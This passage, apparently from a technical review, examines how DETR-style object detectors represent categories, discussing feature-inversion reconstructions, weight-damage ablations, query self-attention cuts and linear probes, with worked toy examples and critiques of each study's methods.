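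Duplicates are another possible explanation and would also account for the pattern by object size. A large bus covers many tokens, so many of the best proposals may lie on it, and the first decoder layer would then receive many similar queries. A small object covers few tokens and attracts fewer duplicates. Lee and colleagues' results make this plausible, since their first layer scored 15.1 AP with its duplicates and 47.5 without them. But that layer had learned to produce duplicates, while the first layer of Deformable DETR had not. Applying non-maximum suppression to both of Fu and colleagues' first layers would show how much of the 4.2-point difference remains.

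Under either explanation, a rich start can contain substantial category information even if the first layer is weak. A rich start clearly helped the one-decoder-layer models in *Efficient DETR*. Their only decoder layer had to produce the final predictions, whereas in a six-layer decoder the other five layers can improve on the first layer's output. Fu and colleagues also trained a one-layer detector, which picks its starting boxes from large patches of the image. It scored 42.6 AP with about 107 queries per image, almost the same as the 42.7 AP of AdaMixer, a six-layer detector with 100 queries.

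A detector retrained with only one decoder layer can also score far lower than predictions read from the first layer of a deeper decoder. In *D3ETR*, reducing Conditional DETR's decoder from six layers to one lowered AP by 17.8 points in models with a ResNet-50 backbone trained for 12 epochs. The AP of one decoder layer evidently depends too much on the design and training of the whole model to measure how much category information a query holds at that depth.

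### Where the class head cannot be used

When B's "bus" score falls to 0.045 in the invented example, the query may still encode the bus in a form that the head does not use, or it may have lost most of its information about the bus. Researchers need a probe trained separately from the model to tell these cases apart.

Auxiliary losses also train the head only on vectors at the end of a decoder layer, so its output partway through a layer is as hard to interpret as an early layer's output in a language model. Reading the scores between self-attention and cross-attention would otherwise be useful for seeing how much of a change came from other queries and how much from the image.

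For the same reason, the class head can't be used to read the original DETR's encoder, and in Efficient DETR and the DINO detector it can be used only on the last encoder layer. A "bus" score of 0.40 after the first decoder layer therefore doesn't show whether the query copied the category from the image tokens or formed it within that layer.

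## Reconstructing images from each stage of DETR, 2024 and 2025

In feature inversion, researchers train a separate network to reconstruct the image from a stage's activations, so the method works on DETR's backbone and encoder, where the class head does not. The result is an image instead of a score, so it can reveal properties that nobody thought to test for.

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), at Ruhr University Bochum, applied the method to every stage of DETR, and published the final version in 2026 as *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*. They found that a colour typical of an object's category gradually replaces the object's actual colour as the image passes through the model. This suggests that DETR turns a particular bus into a prototype, a general picture of a bus. But the prototype could instead come from the network that reconstructs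 the images.

### Inverting one module at a time

The usual approach needs a separate inverse network for each stage, running all the way back to the pixels. Rathjens and colleagues instead inverted DETR's four modules separately. Write x for the image and b, e, d and h for the outputs of the backbone, encoder, decoder and prediction heads. Four inverse networks then learn to undo one module each:

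- G₁ predicts x from b
- G₂ predicts b from e
- G₃ predicts e from d
- G₄ predicts d from h

Training minimises the squared error between each network's prediction and the true values. Three of these networks, applied in sequence as G₁(G₂(G₃(d))), turn the decoder's output d into an image. Inverting all four stages separately would require training networks that span one, two, three and four modules, or ten modules in total, while the modular method trains four.

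The inverse networks have less data to reconstruct the image from at each stage. For the 765 by 911 pixel example image, the sizes given earlier work out as follows.

| Stage | Numbers available | Share of the image's numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input image | 2,090,745 | 100% |
| Backbone output | 1,425,408 | 68% |
| Encoder output | 178,176 | 8.5% |
| Decoder output | 25,600 | 1.2% |
| Category scores and boxes | 9,600 | 0.5% |

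These counts are only a rough measure of information, since one number can encode a lot and neighbouring pixels are largely redundant. But an image reconstructed from the decoder has about 80 times as many numbers as the activations it was made from, so the inverse networks must supply much of the detail from what they learned in training.

### Why the reconstructions look like averages

Suppose a representation says only "bus", and that 70 per cent of the buses in the training images are red, with pixel values (200, 0, 0), and 30 per cent are blue, with values (0, 0, 200). If the inverse network guesses a for the red channel, its expected squared error is

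0.7 (200 − a)² + 0.3 (0 − a)²

This is smallest at a = 0.7 × 200 = 140. The same calculation gives 0 for green and 60 for blue, so the best guess is (140, 0, 60), a purplish red that no bus in the training images has. Its expected error over all three channels is 16,800, compared with 24,000 for always guessing red.

In general, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all images that fit the representation, weighted by how probable they are. If the representation also contained weak evidence about the colour that made red 90 per cent likely, the best guess would be (180, 0, 20). A colour can therefore fade gradually in the reconstructions as the evidence for it weakens.

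When the inverse networks are chained, G₂ and G₃ average over activations rather than pixels, and G₁ then turns the averaged activation into an image. Because G₁ isn't linear, the image it produces from the average of a red bus's and a blue bus's activations may differ from the average of the two pictures. Errors in one inverse network's output also pass to the next network, which was trained on true activations rather than imperfect reconstructions.

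*FeatInv* (Neukirch et al., 2025) used an alternative to squared error. It mapped the features of image classifiers back to images with a conditional diffusion model, which generates a plausible image to fit the features it receives. Given features that encode only "bus", an ideal generator of this kind would draw a red bus 70 per cent of the time and a blue one 30 per cent of the time. The blurred average produced by squared error makes this uncertainty visible, whereas a single picture from the generator would look more natural but wouldn't show whether the colour came from the features or from chance.

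### Six colours for the same object

Rathjens and colleagues made six recoloured versions of objects in COCO images and reconstructed them from each stage of DETR to track how it represents colour. The colour changes were still visible in reconstructions from the backbone, but faded in the encoder and had nearly disappeared by the decoder, where objects took on their typical colours regardless of the colour they were given.

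Some of the fading may happen before the encoder's six layers. If an inverse encoder also has to undo the projection just before the first layer, any colour lost in the projection will look like a loss in the encoder. Reconstructions from inside the encoder help distinguish the two losses, because a loss in the projection would already be visible at the first layer.

Rathjens and colleagues also measured the error between pairs of reconstructions from differently coloured versions of the same image. This error fell up to the encoder and then rose at the decoder, although the colours themselves had nearly disappeared. If DETR discarded colour steadily and nothing else varied, the error would fall at every stage.

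Differences in shape or position could produce such a rise. Suppose a red square of 100 by 100 pixels (200, 0, 0) sits on a grey background (100, 100, 100). If its position differs by 10 pixels horizontally between two reconstructions, 2,000 pixels differ and the total squared error is 60 million. If its position is the same but its red channel differs by 20, the total is only 4 million. Recolouring an object might lead the decoder to a slightly different box or pose, which would raise the pairwise error more than the lost colour difference lowers it. The pairwise error therefore doesn't measure colour alone, and the visible change in the reconstructions is better evidence that the colour differences have shrunk.

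### Changed poses and an added suit

The reconstructions also differ from the photographs in structure. Some show objects in altered poses, and others leave out objects that have no label in COCO. In one case, a suit appears around a tie.

The omissions are consistent with DETR's training. Lamp-posts and kerbs are not COCO categories, so the loss does not require queries to preserve them. Altered poses have a similar explanation, because a box specifies a person's height and width but not the position of their arms.

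The suit is harder to interpret. COCO has a category for ties but none for suits. If 80 per cent of the ties in the training images appear on dark suits with pixel values of about 30, and 20 per cent on white shirts with values of about 230, the best guess for the pixels beside a tie is 70. An inverse network given only the information "tie" will therefore produce something dark there. The detector may represent a suit inferred from context, or it may represent only the tie, with the inverse networks adding the suit.

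Rathjens and colleagues compared reconstructions from the full class scores with reconstructions from one-hot scores, in which the chosen category has the value 1 and all the others 0. The full scores can contain information beyond the chosen category. For example, DETR might give typical red buses 0.90 for "bus" and 0.05 for "lorry", but typical blue buses 0.80 and 0.15. An inverse network could then learn to reconstruct the red buses in red and the blue ones in blue. With one-hot scores, the network would receive the same input for both and would have to reconstruct both in the same colour, RGB (140, 0, 60).

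Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* that image classifiers' logits retain visual detail, even though a classifier could fit its training data perfectly after discarding everything except the category. A reconstruction can therefore have the right colour or pose even if the activations serve mainly to identify the object's category.

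### Noise, detection errors and the layers in between

In another test, Rathjens and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the tokens with noise, which would be about 139 of the 696 tokens for the example image. This bears on how widely DETR spreads information about an object. If noise replaces the token on a bus's front wheel, an inverse network can restore the wheel from neighbouring tokens that contain related information. But it might also restore the wheel because buses usually have one, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the neighbours contained information about this particular wheel. A failed repair is also inconclusive, because the inverse networks may handle noise badly if they learned only from ordinary activations.

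The study also examines 200 missed and false detections. Reconstructions can help show where in the network such an error arose. If DETR misses a bus that is clearly visible in the encoder's reconstruction but absent from the decoder's, the encoder's output still described the bus, and the decoder probably failed to pick it up. If the bus is already missing from the encoder's reconstruction, the error may have started earlier. This reasoning works best for large objects, because leaving out a small one adds very little to an inverse network's reconstruction error. A person measuring 30 by 30 pixels covers only 0.13 per cent of the example image.

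Reconstructions from intermediate layers changed gradually, with no sudden jump from a detailed image to a prototype. The residual connections make this plausible. But the predicted category could still change abruptly. If the probability of "bus" rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while that of "lorry" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the top category switches even though the average picture changes only slightly.

### Where the typical colours come from

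The simplest objection to stored prototypes is that an inverse network can produce a typical bus from the category label alone. In the comparison with one-hot scores, the input vector contains no colour, so any colour that its category gives to a reconstruction must come from the inverse networks and their training images. Colour in the reconstructions from the decoder could have the same source.

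An inverse network can even draw a typical colour when the real colour is present in the activations. Suppose the red value of stop signs averages 180 and varies little, with a standard deviation σ of 5. Suppose also that a layer stores this value as a number z with random noise of standard deviation τ = 20. If both are normally distributed, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is

guess = 180 + σ² / (σ² + τ²) × (z − 180)

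The factor here is 25 / 425, or about 0.06. If an experimenter lowers the sign's red value by 100, z falls to about 80, but the reconstructed value falls only to about 174, so the sign still looks normal in the reconstruction. Yet a simple classifier that separates ordinary signs from recoloured ones at z = 130 would be right about 99 per cent of the time. The colour change can be decoded from z, but the inverse network mostly removes it because it was trained on ordinary photographs, where a large departure from 180 is almost always noise.

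The same formula gives a factor of 0.96 if the noise has a standard deviation of only 1, in which case the reconstruction would show the new colour almost fully. Reconstructions from the backbone did show the recolouring, so the inverse networks don't always impose typical colours. The experiment therefore shows that the representation of colour changes between the backbone and the decoder. Colour either becomes weaker relative to other variation or takes a form that is harder to invert, but the experiment doesn't show that it is gone.

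Rathjens and colleagues ran several controls. They fine-tuned the inverse networks with a reconstruction loss, which addresses the concern that the networks are too weak, or too poorly matched to one another, to reproduce the colours. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the bias towards typical colours, because the loss rewards the most likely colours in the training images. They also repeated the training, which addresses the concern that the results depend on one unusual run. But inverse networks that learn from the same photographs will learn the same associations between objects and colours, so agreement between runs is not evidence that the colours come from DETR.

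The third control, detection accuracy on the recoloured images, is more informative because it doesn't involve the inverse networks. If DETR detects a blue stop sign nearly as well as a red one, its output doesn't depend much on that colour, so it could discard the colour without harm. This makes a loss of colour more plausible but doesn't establish it, since a detector can carry information it never uses, like the fourth number in the toy bus query.

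These controls make a technical artefact less likely, but they do not resolve the main objection. A more direct test would train the inverse networks on images in which objects have random colours, so that the networks could not learn typical colours. If the decoder's reconstructions still failed to show an object's colour, there would be much stronger evidence that DETR had discarded it. Training a probe to predict the colour from the queries would test the same thing with less computation.

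Rathjens and Wiskott (2024), in *Antagonism between Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, found that training a network to classify and training it to reconstruct its input interfere with each other. This gives some independent reason to expect a detector to lose detail. But a representation can lose detail without becoming a prototype. For example, a query could hold "bus", a box and a few remaining features, without anything that resembles a picture of a typical bus.

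### Categories in the reconstructed images

Rathjens and colleagues never train a probe to test whether categories can be decoded at each stage. A viewer who recognises a bus in a reconstruction has classified it themselves, and DETR may not have done so at that stage.

They also report detection AP on the reconstructed images, which comes closer to showing what information about objects each stage contains. The inverse networks receive nothing about the photograph except the activations at the chosen stage. If a detector finds buses in the reconstructions where the photographs had them, those activations must have contained information about the buses. However, reading that information took a chain of inverse networks and a whole detector, not a simple classifier. The inverse networks might also have assembled the buses themselves from information about wheels and windows.

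A low AP would be harder to interpret. Reconstructions are blurred averages, unlike the photographs detectors are trained on, so a detector may fail on them even when the activations clearly encode the category. Squared error also gives little weight to some differences that distinguish categories. A white bus and a white lorry of the same size share most of their pixel values, so confusing them adds little to an inverse network's loss but a lot to a class head's.

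### DETR and ViT-B/16

Rathjens and colleagues also inverted ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained to classify whole images. It splits an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each into a token of 768 numbers, and passes the tokens through twelve layers of self-attention. It keeps one token per patch to the end and, unlike DETR, has no convolutional backbone, object queries, or decoder.

The authors acknowledge that the models differ in dataset, objective and backbone, so differences between the two sets of reconstructions are hard to attribute to any one cause. Such choices also affect reconstructions from other encoders. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* (2026) trained a lightweight network to reconstruct images from four kinds of frozen vision encoder, and found that reconstructions were consistently better with image-centred training objectives and with higher spatial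 resolution.

Rathjens and colleagues tested the three confounds, and the results point mainly to the backbone. The models' dimensions make this plausible. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels contains 768 numbers, the same as a ViT-B/16 token, so the first step can in principle keep all the information. A DETR cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, but its encoder token has only 256.

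This doesn't contradict the finding that recolouring survives DETR's backbone. The backbone can preserve an object's colour and still affect how easily later layers lose it, for example by storing it in a few weak features that the projection or the encoder then suppresses. But the backbone's possible role limits what researchers can conclude about transformers from the comparison. If the backbone accounts for most of the difference, DETR's typical colours can't be attributed to its detection training alone, and they may not appear in a detector such as RF-DETR, whose backbone is a vision transformer. For the same reason, results from probes that measure categories layer by layer in ViT may not carry over to DETR.

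## Damaging attention layers to see what classification needs, 2025

Predictions and reconstructions from a layer help show what it contains, but not whether the rest of the detector depends on it. Researchers can test this by damaging the layer in a trained detector and measuring how the detector's performance changes. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) did this to the original DETR, Deformable DETR and the DINO detector, and scored categories and boxes separately. Heavy damage to all of DETR's encoder self-attention badly impaired both. Lighter damage to a single encoder layer barely affected classification, so the researchers concluded that several layers encode category information redundantly.

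Hütten and colleagues, at the University of Wuppertal, disabled weights in trained detectors without retraining them. They borrowed the method from neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does by impairing it. In most papers on detectors, an ablation instead means removing a component and training a new model without it, as Carion and colleagues did with DETR's encoder. Hütten and colleagues also released DeepDissect, a Python library for running experiments like theirs on detectors in MMDetection.

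### Which weights the damage reaches

Hütten and colleagues damage the three matrices that produce an attention layer's queries, keys and values (A, B and C in the attention formula). They divide the matrices into strips of 32 weights, the width of one attention head, and set randomly chosen strips to zero. In DETR, the three matrices hold 768 × 256 weights per layer, or 6,144 strips, so a damage level of 30 per cent sets about 1,840 strips to zero.

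The researchers damaged encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and decoder cross-attention in separate experiments. In one series they zeroed 5, 15, 30 or 50 per cent of the weights in all layers of one kind, and in another they zeroed 30 per cent in a single layer. They also zeroed individual numbers in the query embeddings, the learned vectors for a detector's object queries. For each setting they made 100 random selections of what to zero, ran the damaged detector on COCO's validation images each time, and averaged the results.

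Attention scores shrink faster than the share of remaining weights. If a fraction p of the weights is zero, the average value vector over the random selections is 1 − p times the original. An attention score multiplies a damaged query by a damaged key, so its average is (1 − p)² times the original, ignoring bias terms. That is 0.49 at 30 per cent damage and 0.25 at 50 per cent. For the two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the attention weights would change as follows:

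- undamaged: 0.88 and 0.12
- 30 per cent damage: 0.73 and 0.27
- 50 per cent damage: 0.62 and 0.38

Heavy damage therefore tends to spread attention more evenly over the image, in addition to weakening and distorting the values.

Deformable DETR and DINO use deformable attention in their encoders and in decoder cross-attention. Deformable attention has no keys, so this flattening can't happen there in the same way. Hütten and colleagues leave damaging the linear layers that choose its sampling points and weights to future work, so they apparently damaged only the value matrix there. They left the feed-forward networks, residual connections and prediction heads intact in all three detectors.

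### Separate scores for boxes and categories

For boxes, the study uses generalised intersection over union (gIoU), which also distinguishes between near and distant misses. If U is the area that the two boxes cover together and E is the area of the smallest box that encloses both,

gIoU = IoU − (E − U) / E

If a bus has an annotated box of 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 150 pixels too far to the right, the boxes do not overlap and the IoU is 0. The smallest box enclosing both covers 25,000 pixels and the two boxes together cover 20,000, so the gIoU is −0.2. If the predicted box is 400 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is still 0 but the gIoU falls to −0.6. A perfect box scores 1 on both measures.

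For categories, the study uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For "bus", precision is the share of "bus" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of buses that the detector labels as buses:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Hütten and colleagues first pair predicted boxes with annotated boxes by gIoU, using the Hungarian algorithm and ignoring categories. They exclude "unmatched or invalid detections", compute F1 for each category from the remaining pairs, and average the results, giving more weight to categories with more objects.

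Suppose ten pairs remain, with six people and four buses, and the detector labels one person as a bus and one bus as a person. F1 is 0.83 for "person" and 0.75 for "bus", and the weighted average is 0.80, the same as the share of correct labels.

The undamaged detectors, which came ready-trained from MMDetection, scored as follows.

| Detector | gIoU (%) | F1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DETR | 70.35 | 85.17 |
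| Deformable DETR | 73.99 | 85.67 |
| DINO detector | 81.27 | 84.88 |

DINO's boxes score about 11 points higher than DETR's, but its F1 is slightly lower. By these measures, the newer detectors improved at locating objects but not at classifying the ones they located.

Almost any shift in a box changes its gIoU, whereas F1 changes only when a different category has the highest probability, so a query whose "bus" probability falls from 0.84 to 0.5 may still count as fully correct. Hütten and colleagues predicted for this kind of reason that box scores would fall more, and they did. The gap therefore doesn't show that the damaged layers matter more for boxes than for categories.

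### Damage to every layer at once

Hütten and colleagues found that the encoder was the most sensitive part of DETR. They had expected decoder attention to be the most sensitive, followed by the query embeddings and then the encoder, based on the retraining results of Carion and colleagues. The table gives changes in percentage points where Hütten and colleagues state them.

| Damaged part | DETR | Deformable DETR | DINO detector |
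| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder self-attention | gIoU −39 and F1 −29 at 50% damage | about half as severe as in DETR | minor losses in both |
| Decoder cross-attention | gIoU −26 at 50% damage; F1 stable until then | gIoU falls; F1 unaffected | gIoU falls; F1 rises |
| Decoder self-attention | gIoU almost unchanged; F1 slightly up at higher levels | negligible | larger effect than in the other two |
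| Query embeddings | gIoU −9 and F1 about −5 at most | about −6 at only 5% damage; similar to DETR at 50% | minimal |

The 29-point loss from flattening the encoder's attention is good evidence that the trained decoder needs the encoder's output in roughly its usual form, but it doesn't measure how much category information the encoder adds. The damage gives the decoder tokens unlike any in its training. If the flattened attention mixes information about the road into the tokens for a bus, it may also obscure category information that the backbone had already supplied. A DETR trained without an encoder loses much less, which is consistent with this result because that model could adapt during training.

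DETR cannot classify anything without cross-attention, because its queries have no other access to the image. Yet F1 stayed stable with 30 per cent of the weights zeroed in all six cross-attention layers. A similar result for another component is therefore weak evidence that classification doesn't need it.

Hütten and colleagues attribute Deformable DETR's smaller performance losses to deformable attention, which limits each query to a few important tokens. But the damage also affected different parts of the attention computation, a difference they do not discuss, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Zeroing strips in DETR disturbs both where a query attends and what it receives, whereas in a deformable layer it directly disturbs only what the query receives. Damaging only the value matrix in all three detectors would make the comparison fairer.

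The query embeddings also have different functions in the three detectors. DETR's are only position vectors, which fits the finding that it loses more performance on boxes than on categories. Hütten and colleagues attribute Deformable DETR's sudden 6-point drop to its additional parameters, which in their analysis mainly help distinguish the more frequent categories. They call this overfitting, but frequent categories also give a detector more examples to learn useful distinctions from. A test of overfitting would have to compare performance on training and validation images.

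### Damage to one layer at a time

Damaging a single layer of DETR's encoder changed F1 by 0.44 to 1.1 points, with no trend by depth. From the fourth layer onward, the box score fell further the deeper the damaged layer was. Hütten and colleagues infer that the encoder refines features for locating objects mainly in its deeper half, while information that distinguishes categories is "redundantly encoded across multiple blocks" (encoder or decoder layers).

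In the decoder, damaging any one layer's cross-attention slightly raised F1, by up to 1.3 points at the fourth layer. The box losses grew as the damaged layer got deeper, up to the fifth, and were smaller at the sixth. Hütten and colleagues had expected deeper layers to matter more throughout, in line with the steady rise in AP that Carion and colleagues measured. Hütten and colleagues suggest that training dynamics may limit DETR's ability to classify, but they do not test this.

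Damaging any one of Deformable DETR's first five encoder layers had little effect, but damaging the last lowered gIoU by 3.6 points. Hütten and colleagues conclude that this layer concentrates the representations needed for boxes. They do not consider that damage there may matter more because the layer's output goes straight to the decoder, whereas later encoder layers can partly correct errors from the first five. Damaging a single layer's cross-attention also had little effect in Deformable DETR, and damaging any single attention layer in DINO had almost none.

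Some of the single-layer effects in DETR are about as large as the difference in F1 between two undamaged versions of DINO. Hütten and colleagues also trained their own DINO detector with MMDetection's standard settings, and its F1 was 85.45, compared with 84.88 for the ready-trained one, a difference of 0.57 points. Averaging over 100 random selections makes the measured effects more reliable for the one DETR they damaged, but another DETR, trained from a different random start, might have its peak at a different layer.

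### Whether the layers hold categories redundantly

If several layers supply the same category information, the detector can do without any one of them, so damaging one layer would reduce classification accuracy only slightly. The loss would also be small if each layer made a separate contribution and together they supplied more than the detector needed.

In the toy example, the query ends with the vector (2, 0, 1), from which the class head computes a probability of 0.84 for "bus". Suppose the query was at (1.6, 0, 0.8) before the last layer, and that layer's attention added (0.4, 0, 0.2). If damage removed this contribution and nothing else changed, the logits would be 2.4 for "bus", 0 for "person" and 0.8 for "no object". The probability of "bus" would fall to 0.77. The slot would still report a bus, even though no other layer duplicated the missing contribution, because the residual connection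 preserved what earlier layers had supplied.

The same can happen to an image token in the encoder. The backbone's output already contains some category information, and the residual connections can carry it past a damaged attention layer. The layer's intact feed-forward network and later layers can then process it, so F1 could stay high even if the damaged layer had never encoded a category.

The contrast between damaging one layer and damaging all six also partly reflects the number of weights zeroed. Zeroing half the weights in six layers removes ten times as many as zeroing 30 per cent in one. If losses grew in proportion to the number of zeroed weights, a 29-point loss in the first case would imply a 2.9-point loss in the second. The observed changes, 0.44 to 1.1 points, are smaller than 2.9, but much closer to it than to 29. Redundancy could explain the remaining difference, as could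 the disproportionate shrinking of attention scores at higher damage levels. Comparing one layer with all six at the same 30 per cent would remove part of this uncertainty.

Other networks with residual connections also tolerate the loss of single layers. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that, in transformers that classify whole images, removing any one block after the first did little harm, while removing more blocks gradually lowered performance. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports similar behaviour in a language model, where only the first layer was crucial. It also cites a 2016 study by Veit and colleagues, in which residual networks survived the deletion of layers but convolutional networks without residual connections did not. DETR's architecture would therefore lead us to expect only small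 losses when a single layer is damaged, regardless of what its layers represent.

One difference is that DETR's first encoder layer was no more important for categories than the others, perhaps because the backbone has already done the early processing that the first layer does in the other models. The damage was also milder, because Hütten and colleagues zeroed 30 per cent of one layer's attention weights instead of deleting the layer.

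Researchers disagree about how to interpret this tolerance. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* relates it to the redundancy found earlier in residual networks. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), a study of language models, concludes that the middle layers are somewhat uniform but not redundant. Layers can share a format, so the model still works when one is missing, even though each layer changes the vectors in its own way.

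There is some evidence that detectors also have more layers than they need. *Le-DETR* (2026) describes a real-time detector trained with six decoder layers that ran with only the first five without losing accuracy, saving 0.26 milliseconds. Auxiliary losses already train the fifth layer to make usable predictions, so this result is little evidence about encoder layers.

A stronger test of the redundancy claim would also damage what the residual connections carry. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) ran a similar test on image classifiers, setting 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a block's input features to zero. If doing this to one DETR encoder layer sharply lowered F1, while damaging its attention weights did not, the category information must have been bypassing the attention through the residual connections. A null result can mislead, however. In the 2021 work, zeroing image-patch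 features at the last layer of the vision transformers had no effect because those models do not use these features for their final prediction.

Damaging two or more encoder layers together would also help distinguish between these explanations. If each layer holds a full copy of the information, F1 should stay high until few intact layers remain. If the information accumulates across layers, the "bus" logit should fall with each additional damaged layer, even while "bus" remains the top category. Recording the logits as well as F1 would reveal that decline.

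### Lost objects and duplicates

The F1 procedure also has the problem that it excludes some detections before scoring. In the earlier example of ten objects with an F1 of 0.80, suppose damage causes the detector to miss exactly the two objects it had mislabelled. If those two are then excluded, F1 rises to 1.00 even though the detector finds only eight objects. Objects that are hard to classify are often hard to detect, so this might explain some of the small gains in F1 after damage to cross-attention.

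Hütten and colleagues do not define an invalid detection, and the F1 score depends on that definition. If they exclude low-confidence predictions, missed objects can disappear from the score. If they keep all predictions, almost every object will be paired with some box, and F1 will include categories from queries that score too low for the detector to report. Publishing the number of remaining pairs before and after each kind of damage would show whether the gains come from better classification or from the loss of difficult objects.

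Under either rule, surplus duplicates remain unmatched and do not lower F1. This matters most for decoder self-attention, through which queries suppress duplicates. Hütten and colleagues found it almost dispensable in DETR and suggest saving computation by passing the query embeddings directly to cross-attention. But they do not report AP, which duplicates can lower drastically, as they did before the last layer of Lee and colleagues' detector. A score that excludes unmatched predictions would not reflect most of that loss, so the F1 result is not a sound basis for removing decoder self-attention.

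Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*, disabled a much smaller part of the self-attention in trained DETR and DINO detectors. In each of 710 images, they chose one annotated object and found the two queries that fitted it best. They then blocked the second-best query from attending to the best one in decoder layer 3. As a control, they blocked a query with little or no overlap with the object from attending to the same best query. They scored each prediction by multiplying the probability of the correct category by the overlap between the predicted and annotated boxes.

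Relative to the control, the runner-up's score rose by 0.096 in DETR and by 0.037 in DINO. This rise would be expected if information from the leader normally lowers the runner-up's score. Zhang and Zhang do not claim to have identified this mechanism, and they note that the cut may also put the decoder into a state that never occurred in training.

The average score over all objects in the image fell slightly, by 0.006 in DETR and 0.009 in DINO, when each object stayed paired with its original query. When Zhang and Zhang matched objects and queries again after the cut, the drop was 0.007 in DINO and only 0.002 in DETR, where it was no longer distinguishable from zero. These results come from selected cases, and a smaller test on 128 COCO images per detector did not meet its requirement of a clear response to the cut.

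The recovery in DETR suggests another reason why damage can leave F1 unchanged. Hütten and colleagues match predictions to objects by their boxes, so if damage disrupts the query that originally detected a bus, another query with a good box can be matched to the bus instead. The redundant information may therefore be in other queries rather than in other layers. Tracking each original query through the damaged model would show which is the case.

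### DINO's content queries and its resilience

In DINO, only the queries' starting content comes from learned vectors. When Hütten and colleagues set all these content vectors to zero in the trained detector, gIoU rose by 0.03 points and F1 by 1.15. They had already noticed that 58 per cent of the numbers in the vectors were within 0.05 of zero, compared with about 4 per cent in the query embeddings of DETR and Deformable DETR. That share depends partly on a vector's overall scale, so the zeroing test is better evidence that the trained detector doesn't need the content vectors.

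To check the result, they trained two DINO detectors themselves, one with learned content and one with the content fixed at zero:

| Detector | gIoU (%) | F1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with learned content | 81.63 | 85.45 |
| The same detector, content set to zero after training | 81.61 | 87.64 |
| Trained with content fixed at zero | 81.08 | 86.90 |

Hütten and colleagues conclude that the content vectors help early in training and become irrelevant later. The second claim is well supported, since removing the vectors did not measurably harm either of two separately trained detectors. The evidence for an early benefit is weaker. It rests mainly on the 0.55-point difference in gIoU between the first and last rows, with one training run for each, while the two ordinary DINO detectors in the study differ by 0.36 points. Scores from early in training would test for this benefit more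 directly.

They also infer that DINO's encoder has taken over the function of these vectors. This is true of positions by design, but the experiment doesn't establish it for categories, because queries with zero content start as empty as in the original DETR, and the decoder can still gather category information through cross-attention. At most, the fixed vectors could favour some categories over others in general, and removing that bias might account for part of the rise in F1.

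Hütten and colleagues attribute DINO's resilience mainly to a training rule called "look forward twice". Each DINO decoder layer predicts a correction to the previous layer's box. Under the rule, the loss on one layer's box also trains the previous layer's correction, so neighbouring layers learn to work together. They argue that this spreads knowledge of boxes and categories across the whole detector.

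The rule applies to boxes in the decoder and could affect categories or the encoder only indirectly, yet DINO's encoder also resisted damage. DINO also differs from the basic Deformable DETR in its denoising training, its category loss on the encoder and its use of the encoder's boxes as starting positions. Any of these might make it more resilient. For instance, when a query starts with a good box, one decoder layer's failure to improve that box does less harm.

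Comparing the three detectors isn't enough to separate these causes. Training DINO with and without the rule, then damaging both versions in the same way, would isolate the rule's effect. Hütten and colleagues propose a related experiment on the versions of Deformable DETR that refine boxes from layer to layer or start from the encoder's proposals. These versions don't use the rule, so if they were as resilient as DINO, the rule could hardly be the main cause.

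## Category probes and feature dictionaries, 2023 to 2026

Zeroing a layer's attention weights tests how well a detector classifies without them, but doesn't show what the layer's activations encode. To look for categories in the activations, researchers can train a small classifier on them, compare them with the model's own class vectors, label individual neurons, or express each activation as a sum of learned features.

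Most of this work concerns vision transformers that classify whole images, not detectors. Only two published studies of this kind seem to cover DETR. One fitted category vectors in the encoder, and the other probed the object queries for depth and position.

### Linear probes and control labels

A linear probe has the same form as DETR's class head:

p = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is an activation vector from the layer being tested, and W has one row per category. Researchers measure the probe's accuracy on held-out images. For COCO's 80 categories and 256-dimensional vectors, the probe has 80 × 256 + 80 = 20,560 parameters.

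High probe accuracy shows only that the categories are decodable, and it needs a baseline for comparison. If 30 per cent of the test objects are people, a probe that always predicts "person" is right 30 per cent of the time.

Control labels test whether a probe has learned categories or memorised examples. The researcher gives each object a random category, uses it for all of that object's tokens, and trains a new probe on these labels. Suppose the original probe scores 85 per cent on real labels and the new one scores 40 per cent on control labels. This could happen if tokens from one bus are in both the training and the test set, because the new probe can then learn to match that bus to its random label. Keeping all tokens from an image in the same set should bring the control score down to chance.

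A probe on the same network with random weights is another useful control, because even untrained layers pass on colours and textures that a probe can use to guess some categories.

### Reading tokens with the model's own class vectors

A trained classifier already has one vector per category in its output layer. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied these vectors to tokens throughout the network. The models predict from a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the image tokens. Training fits the output matrix E only to the class token after the last block (a block is one layer of attention plus its feed-forward network). Vilas and colleagues multiplied E by every token after every block:

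scores = E x

identifiability = 1 − (rank of the right class) / (number of classes)

The rank counts from zero, so a token scores 1 when the right class comes first. With 1,000 classes, a token still scores 0.9 when the right class comes 101st. The average can therefore be high even if the right class doesn't come first for most tokens.

The average rose over the blocks in all seven models tested. After the last block of ViT-B/32, a model with 12 blocks and patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the right class ranked first for 61 per cent of image tokens, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. The other models ranged from 52 to 90 per cent, and the highest-scoring model had only 100 classes.

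This is evidence that image tokens come to represent categories although training never applied the class vectors to them. DETR's encoder tokens are in a similar position. But Vilas and colleagues also found that the information depends heavily on exchange between tokens. When they blocked attention between different image tokens in ViT-B/32, the rate fell from 60.73 to 0.12 per cent. Blocking attention from the image tokens to the class token changed nothing. (The first cut also puts the model in a state it never met in training, which may account for part of the drop.)

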